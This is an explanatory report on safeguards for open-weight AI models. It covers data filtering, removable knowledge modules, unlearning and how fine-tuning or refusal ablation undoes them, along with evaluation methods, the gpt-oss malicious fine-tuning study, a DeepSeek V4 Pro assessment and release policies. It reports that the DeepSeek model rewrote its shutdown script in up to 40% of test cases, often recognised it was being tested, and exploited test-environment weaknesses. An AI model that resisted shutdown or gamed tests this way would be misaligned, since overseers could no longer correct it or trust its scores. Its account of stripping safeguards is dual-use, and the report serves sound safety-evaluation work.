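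The figure of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned in pretraining. It does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times the resources to fine-tune the model. When Rathi and Radford attacked their models by fine-tuning, filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which eased a worry that a model has to understand a hazard to recognise it.

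The hardest test so far came from protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish these models' weights, and the usual safeguard has been to filter the training data. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. The filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins. Even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79.

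That is tiny compared with the cost of the original training. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (3 × 10⁹ parameters) × (315 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

Recovery took between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or less than half of one percent of that.

The averages also hid large differences between virus families. Most of the drop in performance at predicting the effects of viral mutations came from one family, and performance on some others barely changed. A validator who saw only the average could think the filter protected against those viruses too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) judged filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable, and noted that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights.

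### Training against a subject

A developer can also use pretraining to push a model away from a hazardous subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined this with filtering, again using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. They removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

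They compared the result with other defences by counting the tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model perform as well as an unfiltered one. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The loss figures show the change in prediction error from the unfiltered model, so a higher figure means worse performance.

| Defence | Loss on general text | Loss on biology questions | Loss on medical questions | Tokens needed to recover |
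|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Recovery took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Suppression did little harm to performance on general text but some harm to biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep. The unlearned model appeared to know the least about medicine before the attack, yet it recovered with a fourteenth of the tokens that the suppressed model needed. A low score on a hazardous subject is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge will be hard to restore.

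The 20-fold improvement is also less impressive in absolute terms. The model trained on about 20 billion tokens, and an attacker could undo the suppression with about 0.01% as much text. In a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered one, but by the end it did no worse than the token-filtered one.

Other attempts to build safety into pretraining have been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote biology documents to contain false information and mixed them into the last phase of training, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The team thinks the models learned enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. They also tested models from a 2025 project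 in which Maini and colleagues designed pretraining to make models behave safely. The filtered versions of these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

### Putting risky knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer that wants to give vetted virologists a more knowledgeable version has to train a second model, which is extremely expensive for frontier models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method called GRAM, which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic to avoid training a second model.

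GRAM adds extra groups of neurons, called modules, to every layer of a model, one for each risky subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, it learns in the usual way. When it trains on virology, it can draw on its general knowledge, but training changes only the virology module. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, which the developer can later delete. With four modules, each present or absent, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

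The researchers tried this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as filtering would have, without harming general performance. The model also resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one. These results held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and attacks required relatively more resources as the models grew.

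With GRAM, a developer that wants to publish weights could release the version without the risky modules and offer the full version to vetted users on its own servers, though it would then have to guard the modules against theft. But the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with real tasks, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model. As with filtering, an attacker with suitable data can presumably teach the released model the missing subject again.

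All of these methods assume that a dangerous ability can be separated from general intelligence. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the US company that released the open-weight model Inkling in 2026, gives a reason to think this is true in biology. Much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which conditions and materials work, which a model learns from particular documents and cannot easily work out for itself. Thinking Machines presents this as a hypothesis and relies on other groups' filtering results, including those of O'Brien and colleagues. It also accepts that a capable model might work out what the developer removed.

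Cybersecurity looks like a worse candidate, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. It is probably serious for the strongest models, whose danger in this field comes more from general programming skill than from any set of documents.

It is also uncertain whether these results apply to much larger models. The models in the language experiments by O'Brien, Rathi, Glarou and the GRAM researchers had at most 6.9 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many. Filtering has tended to become more effective as models grow, but those small models answered directly, and the trend may not continue in much larger ones that reason at length and use search tools.

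### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

A developer that has already pretrained a model without any of these precautions can still try to protect it afterwards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) proposed an influential method meant to keep a model safe even after someone fine-tunes it. The method repeatedly simulates an attack on the model during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes less progress.

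The early results looked promising, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes in the test, even random variation between runs, could make such defences look much more durable than they were. O'Brien and colleagues later left Tamirisa's method out of their comparisons because it was expensive and delicate. They noted that in outside tests it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and had made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

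Unlearning methods try to erase a model's knowledge of a subject. One common method scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text while keeping its representation of other text the same. Circuit breaking similarly redirects the internal signals that hazardous text produces. Both can work well against someone who only sends prompts. But fine-tuning often reverses them within dozens of steps, probably because they mostly change how the model uses its knowledge rather than removing it.

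Developers of defences often claim much more resistance than outsiders can confirm. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best independently confirmed result was several hundred steps. Part of the gap may come from the units, because a step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples amount to only 625 steps.

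Unlearning is still worth adding to a filtered model, since circuit breaking protected against a weakness that filtering did not address. Unlearning alone deserves little credit as a safeguard. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers might get better results by running unlearning methods for much longer or during pretraining, and Glarou and Jaggi's results support this.

### What to require before giving credit

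An assessor should first ask for tests against several kinds of attack, including fine-tuning on hazardous text and on harmless text, supplying the missing information through prompts or search, and changing the model in other ways, such as compressing it or merging it with another model. The tests should also combine attacks, since one combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. Some attacks should be of kinds the developer did not use when building the defence. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) names success against such unseen attacks as a key test. Testers should also repeat each attack with different settings and report the most successful run, not the average, to guard against the problem Qi and colleagues found.

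The developer should state the budget of each attack in terms that others can compare:

- the number of steps, examples and tokens;
- the total computation and its price;
- the cost of obtaining the data;
- the time and skill of the people involved.

Multiples such as "20 times harder" mean little without these figures. Testers should continue until the dangerous ability returns, if their budget allows. If they stop earlier, they have found only a lower bound on the attacker's cost.

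Researchers usually count an ability as restored when the attacked model matches an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Assessors of large models will seldom have that comparison, because a company is unlikely to train a second frontier model to provide it. It is better to compare the attacked model with the capability threshold for the safety level. If the model stays below the threshold, the safeguard has worked, even if the model has recovered some knowledge. If it passes the threshold, the developer cannot use the safeguard to justify a lower level. The assessor should also ask for separate results on each hazardous topic, what the developer filtered, and how much useful ability the model lost.

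Independent testers should run at least some of the attacks, with enough time and computing power to improve on the developer's own. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, though Thinking Machines has since reported them for Inkling. Independent testers need the weights before publication, while the developer can still strengthen the safeguard.

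The last step is to compare the resources needed to remove the safeguard with those of the people who might remove it. A novice working alone may be unable to fine-tune a model at all, so even a weak safeguard could stop them. But a novice can also download a copy that a more skilled group has already modified. The assessor should therefore base the attack budget on the resources of the most capable group likely to publish a modified copy, even when the threshold concerns novices.

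## Testing what the weights can do once safeguards are gone

An open-weight model's grade has to reflect what a capable outsider could turn it into, because people can download altered copies as easily as the original. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, hosted about 7,000 models that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

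Removing safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). No system exists to test the modified copies before people use them, so evaluators have to anticipate these copies when they test the original model.

Developers were slow to test open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study, that developers had judged earlier open-weight models by how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found no public evidence in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models after removing the safeguards. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations at all.

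### Four depths of test

Evaluators can test an open-weight model at four depths, each closer to what a determined attacker would do.

| What evaluators test | Main cost | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The hosted service with its guardrails | An account and the price of the queries | Claims about misuse of that service, but none about downloaded copies |
| The model without guardrails | The same if the developer offers an unfiltered connection, otherwise hardware to run the model | Claims about how an unmodified download behaves |
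| The model with its refusals removed | Often a few hundred dollars of computing | Claims about what the model already knows and can do |
| The model after further training for a dangerous field | Specialists, suitable data and up to millions of dollars of computing | Claims about what a skilled group with a similar budget could make of it |

The cost of testing rises most at the last step. Evaluators can use software published by Dombrowski and colleagues to remove the refusals from a model of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight high-end AI chips. At $5 per chip-hour, the machine costs $40 an hour, so $300 pays for seven and a half hours. For the deepest test, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. At the same price, $1 million pays for 200,000 chip-hours, enough to run 1,000 chips for more than eight days.

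However thorough the testing, a low score rules out a safety level only for attackers who can do no more than the evaluators did. Suppose a hosted model gives useful answers to 5% of dangerous questions. The guardrails may have blocked the rest, the model may have refused them, or it may not know the answers. Evaluators can tell these explanations apart by removing the guardrails first and then the refusals. After the weights are published, only the model's lack of knowledge still offers protection, and an attacker may be able to remove that by training the model further.

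### What refusals hide

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its refusals. They call the difference the safety gap. To estimate it, they combined two scores:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly. The set includes the biology questions used in *Deep Ignorance* and others on chemistry and hacking. Models rarely refuse these questions, and the researchers took the most probable answer even when a model would have refused. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that a model agrees to answer. The researchers used one language model to write 1,111 such requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and another to judge the replies.

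Researchers tested five models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically fewer than 5% of them to up to 95%.

If every model went from 5% to 95%, the safety gap at each end of the range would be:

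1 billion parameters: 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.50

405 billion parameters: 0.85 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.77

The gap grows because the larger model contains more knowledge. With their safeguards in place, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05, so an evaluator who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the largest was no more dangerous than the smallest. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

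The formula assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which may overstate the danger, especially for small models. An accuracy of 55% shows little real knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The true gap may therefore grow faster with model size than it does in these figures. But the study covered only two model families, both with ordinary refusal training, and the gap could be smaller for a model with stronger safeguards in its weights.

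The way evaluators remove the refusals also affects the result. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful examples, the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions usually fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Refusal ablation, which needs no training and edits out the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, left the quality almost unchanged. The multiple-choice scores did not reveal the damage from fine-tuning, so an evaluator who relied on them could miss that fine-tuning had made the model worse at explaining things. Validators should ask for results from more than one method and a check that the model still works well without its refusals.

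### Why tampering gives a better estimate

If an evaluator searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards without changing its weights, the worst behaviour found is only a lower bound on what the model could do, because no search can cover every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of prompt attack with six kinds of tampering, in which the attacker changes the weights or the signals inside the model as it runs.

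They began with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that scored 70% on the same biology questions, where random guessing would score about 25%. They then applied eight unlearning methods to suppress that knowledge and attacked the resulting models. The table shows the best attack of each kind against four of the methods.

| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
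|---|---|---|---|
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper-resistant training | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting received the best overall rating for removing the knowledge while keeping the model useful. The best prompt attack raised the model's score by only two points, so an evaluator who used prompts alone would have thought the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised the score by 40 points, nearly back to the original level. The tamper-resistant model resisted tampering best but became much less fluent. Fine-tuning could undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps.

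Tampering tests are useful for hosted models too. Che and colleagues found that models that were easier to fine-tune back to their old abilities were also easier to attack with prompts, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more of those abilities than the best prompt attack did. Evaluators can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of how a model would fare against jailbreaks not yet invented. Tampering also took less computation than the leading automated searches for attack prompts.

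This relationship was observed in one small model and its variants, and a new kind of prompt attack could break it. A tampering test also gives only a lower bound on what someone with more data or a better method could achieve. That bound is tighter than the one from a prompt test, so a tampering test is the better basis for a safety level.

Results are hard to compare when every developer chooses its own attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this with a shared set of attacks, defences and scoring rules that covers both hostile and benign fine-tuning. It measures general ability as well as harmfulness after each attack, so a defence that prevents harm only by ruining the model does not score well.

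### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company ran the deepest of the four tests. They used a method they called malicious fine-tuning, training a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the High threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

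The researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal methods for reinforcement learning. First they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to research problems with a web browser. The training material included public question sets, OpenAI's own data, and laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find mistakes inserted by another OpenAI model, o3. Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss fell furthest short of experts at spotting such mistakes.

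The researchers compared the result with a version of o3 without refusals, which represented what an attacker might get out of a hosted model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a weaker model should be below High as well. The researchers also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
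|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | Worse, and below the experts | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse, but above the experts | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Set by the best fifth of 12 experts | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

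On the written questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. Grading the released version therefore understates what the weights can do.

A one-point difference on the tacit-knowledge test means little, because some of the results have margins of error several points wide. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports a difference the other way, with gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model. By either figure, the two models were about equal. SecureBio ran four more tests, and on these the fine-tuned model again did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The claim that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 in biology therefore rests mostly on three of the eight tests.

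For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a hacker breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. The training improved the model's score on that set by less than the margin of error, and no version did better than o3. On five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without hints.

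The extra training could add little. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and web searches helped in only 4% of cases. The model's failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as misusing tools, wasting time on slow commands and dropping promising approaches too early. The researchers also gave it many attempts and estimated that it would need 367 per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker studying software on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before then.

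OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also decided that the release would not noticeably advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because on most of the tests at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well. These findings contributed to the decision to release the models, though Wallace and colleagues stressed that their study was only one part of the assessment.

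### How far the gpt-oss result reaches

The argument depends on how far below the High threshold o3 was, and in biology it was close. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time. The exception was the test of published protocols, so the argument relied heavily on that score. A month before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had decided to treat another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

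METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders could therefore confirm that gpt-oss scored no better than o3 on most tests, but not how far it was from the High threshold. The conclusion that it fell short of High was much more certain in cybersecurity, because all the models were far from completing an attack.

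METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, including five of the urgent ones. The review improved the study. For instance, OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate mistakes after METR asked for training data closer to the test. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only changes that would take 14 business days or less, and did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

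The seven-figure budget is what the researchers assumed an attacker could spend, not what OpenAI spent on the experiment. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and suitable data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. That covers many criminal groups and companies, but some states and large laboratories could do more. METR gave an example that OpenAI had placed outside the scope, in which a biology company retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. This could give everyone a more dangerous model even if the company meant no harm.

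Within that budget, the researchers probably did not find the limit of the model's abilities. They acknowledged that their training data was fairly small and left out important skills, including finding unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools and did not have it divide work among several agents. They also did not try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, but they had some evidence that the filter offered little protection. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. This suggests that an attacker would gain little by undoing the filter.

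The researchers gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the other open-weight models. This weakness in the comparison makes the result more cautious, because it probably led them to overstate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

The cyber result is now more than a year old and is weak evidence about newer models. Better general abilities would have fixed most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw, and developers have improved those abilities a great deal since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. People can also give gpt-oss itself better tools, or fine-tune it on material written by models much stronger than o3.

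The study gave OpenAI reasonable grounds for releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, though they were stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. It should not be treated as a permanent rating of the model's risk, and even less as evidence that fine-tuning adds little to open-weight models in general. An attacker today would probably start from a newer model, which makes gpt-oss less of a worry, but only because the alternatives have become more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem and advised developers to measure absolute as well as marginal risk.

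### DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested through an interface

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) is an outside evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned and paid for. The two companies agreed on the fee in advance and did not tie it to the results. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These are good terms for a paid evaluation, although an evaluator that hopes for more work from a client still has some reason to be lenient.

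Concordia tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for five risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its predecessor from April, two other Chinese models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, DeepSeek V4 Pro was less capable than both the best closed model and the best open-weight model. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and could probably make tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting easier.

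The evaluators ran the tests with and without additional guardrails, so they covered the first two depths.

| Test | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a script to avoid being shut down | 40% of relevant cases | 12% of relevant cases |
| Safety score under jailbreaks that adapt to the model's replies | Fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 | 18.2 to 47.3 points better than without guardrails |

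With guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. People who download it and run it without guardrails get the behaviour in the middle column. FAR.AI had already found a similar weakness in May. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) ran adversarial tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro's built-in safeguards, covering weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and called the results "stark".

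The shutdown percentages are less certain than they look because Concordia found that the model often recognised it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown resistance tests. The difference between 40% and 12% is probably better evidence than either figure alone, since the model had similar chances to recognise the test in both conditions. The model also sometimes searched for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, so Concordia checked the model's logs for inflated scores.

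Concordia had access to the model only through an API. Its evaluators could send prompts and read the replies, but could not change the weights. They therefore could not measure:

- what the model would do after someone removed its refusals;
- how much fine-tuning it would take to remove them;
- how dangerous the model could become with further training in biology or hacking;
- whether the model behind the interface was identical to the one people can download.

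Concordia's finding that the model is less capable than its rivals therefore applies only to the unmodified model. It helps that Concordia checked whether refusals had lowered the model's capability scores, but extra training could still raise them. The assessment gives good evidence about two forms of deployment, but it cannot by itself establish the safety level of the published weights. Other researchers could run the missing tests on a downloaded copy without asking DeepSeek.

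### How much testing a release needs

Few developers can afford a test like OpenAI's for every model, and many models don't need one. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that evaluators should match their methods to the particular risks of open weights, because most existing methods assume the developer will keep control of the model. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the standards they label PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

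European law requires regulators to keep the burden of a measure in proportion to its purpose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) applies this principle to AI tests. An evaluation must first give the regulator useful information about the risk. If two evaluations are equally informative, the regulator should require the one that costs less and intrudes less on the company. The cost also shouldn't clearly outweigh what the regulator would learn, given how dangerous the model is and what resources its developer has. A model's open availability is one of the early signs that can justify a more demanding test.

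They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk, or if the test is saturated. In their example, evaluators test whether a model can find unknown flaws in software. A cheap first test, meant to rule out this ability, points the model to the section of code that contains a planted flaw. If the model passes, evaluators can move to a more realistic test, and then to a larger and more expensive one with many different flaws.

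This approach suits open-weight models if evaluators remove the model's refusals before the first test. A refusal can look like a failure, so an evaluator who starts with the released version might stop after the first stage and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the capability. If the model still fails easy tests by a wide margin once its refusals are removed, the evaluator can reasonably stop. If it comes near a capability threshold, the developer should fund further training in that field before deciding whether to publish.

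Tse and colleagues would decide how much scrutiny an open-weight release needs by comparing it with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them would need standard tests, and one well below them would need only simplified tests and self-governance by the industry. This saves effort on weak models, and the comparison is easy to make. But the approach works only while the best closed models are below the dangerous thresholds.

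That is no longer true in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has rated Astra Critical. The UK AI Security Institute found that the most capable open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in that field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If the lag stays the same, open-weight models as capable as Astra will arrive between January and April 2027. By then they could be well behind the best closed models and still need the deepest test, so developers should decide how deeply to test a model by how close it is to a threshold.

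## Deciding whether and how to publish the weights

After testing a model, the developer has to decide whether to publish the weights, offer the model only on its own servers, or choose something in between. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo a release, even a mistaken one. By contrast, an unnecessary delay only postpones the benefits by some months.

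DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 sets out how the company will decide whether and how to publish a model's weights. DeepSeek intends to keep publishing weights, so the policy mostly covers which models the company may publish and on what conditions.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek releases models through two channels: a hosted service, and downloads that mostly carry the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them almost freely. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that each channel needs its own approval, so a model cleared for hosted use does not automatically qualify for download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes separate evaluations, a weaker requirement because one meeting could approve both channels together. A validator should look for a separate decision on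 each channel, with its own reasons.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, seek power, or resist changes to their goals.

程 (2026) explains in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that, in each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Safeguards for the same model may be enough in one channel but not the other.

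DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled access. It uses this comparison to assign the model a level in each area.

| Level | The model's ability in the area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the standard safety assessment, including tests without guardrails |
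| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the red lines, apply safeguards (preferably ones that last after publication), test without guardrails, consider a staged release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Show through a red-line analysis that a safety margin remains, record it internally, and get the committee's approval |

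In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek compares the residual risk with outcomes it considers unacceptable. It refers to the red lines in Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI helped write. Concordia has also tested a DeepSeek model for a fee, so a second outside evaluator would make DeepSeek's conclusions more convincing.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global reports that they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. So some members will have worked on the product they are judging, and the committee can approve a release without any outsider present. However, DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases. A validator should ask whether the evaluators can take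 their concerns directly to the committee, and whether the committee has ever refused a release.

The tests without guardrails improve on testing only the hosted service. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that they apply to every model DeepSeek plans to publish. But for these tests DeepSeek switches off only the protections on its servers and leaves the model's refusals in place. It would also have to test a version without refusals and, for a model near a red line, a version with further training in the dangerous field.

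The levels depend on what a model can do, and its tendencies count only in the wider assessment. A model weaker than the best open-weight model in every area would be L1 throughout, and DeepSeek could publish it without asking the committee even if it tended to resist shutdown. In Concordia's tests, the DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without guardrails, according to ChinaTechNews. An assessor should check that the standard assessment deals with results like this, since the level will not reflect them.

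For each release, DeepSeek promises a model card that lists the risk areas covered, summarises the results (including those from outside evaluators), and gives the reasons for publishing. But it does not commit to publishing the full margin analysis for an L3 model, so outsiders may learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient without learning how large it was.

### A model at L1 in biology and L3 in cyber

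Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is weak in biology but excellent at hacking. The table gives invented scores out of 100, where a higher score means a more dangerous ability. The model is L1 in manipulation and loss of control.

| | Biology | Cyber | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest open-weight model | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Leading closed model | 80 | 85 | 82.5 |
| New model | 50 | 88 | 69 |
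| Resulting level | L1 | L3 | Would be L2 |

If DeepSeek graded the model on its average, the model would be L2. The company would need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but it would not have to document a safety margin, even though the model was better at hacking than any closed competitor. DeepSeek avoids this by grading each area separately and ignoring the overall ranking.

The strictest level has to apply to the whole model, because DeepSeek cannot publish the model's biology capabilities while withholding its hacking capabilities. The L1 grade in biology therefore does not offset the L3 grade in cyber.

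The evaluators would next test the model's cyber abilities without guardrails and estimate the risk. 程 lists five things that DeepSeek records at this stage: the severity of the harm, its likelihood, the uncertainty and where it comes from, the release's marginal contribution to the risk, and its cumulative contribution. DeepSeek then compares the residual risk with its red line for cyberattacks.

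If the analysis shows a sufficient margin, DeepSeek can record it, ask the committee for approval and publish the weights. If the risk is unacceptable, its options include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing a strong model's hacking ability would be difficult because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. DeepSeek would probably offer the model only as a hosted service, if that service passed a separate assessment, which could count filters, monitoring and account bans as safeguards.

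The result depends on how well the evaluators elicited the model's abilities. If weak prompts had lowered its cyber score by five points, to 83, DeepSeek would have rated it L2. The result also depends on which closed models are used as references. A developer that used an old or unusually weak one would rate too many models L3, while one that included models available only to a few testers would rate fewer models L3. The validator needs the list of reference models, the date of each comparison, and evidence that the evaluators tried as hard with the new model as with the others.

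### Why the bar is lower for open models

Concordia AI and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models, published their framework for open-weight releases in November 2026. DeepSeek starts by comparing a model with its competitors, whereas Tse and colleagues start with the harm it could enable. They judge four factors together:

- **Deployment environment:** the settings in which people will run the model, and the controls there. Publication opens up settings that the developer cannot foresee.
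- **Threat source:** the people or faults that could cause harm. Publication lets in everyone from casual users to teams with resources like the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible. For an open-weight model, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can prevent, withstand and recover from the harm, for example through DNA-order screening or better cyber defences.

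A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together create more risk than society can absorb. The framework recommends an overall judgement and gives no formula for combining the factors.

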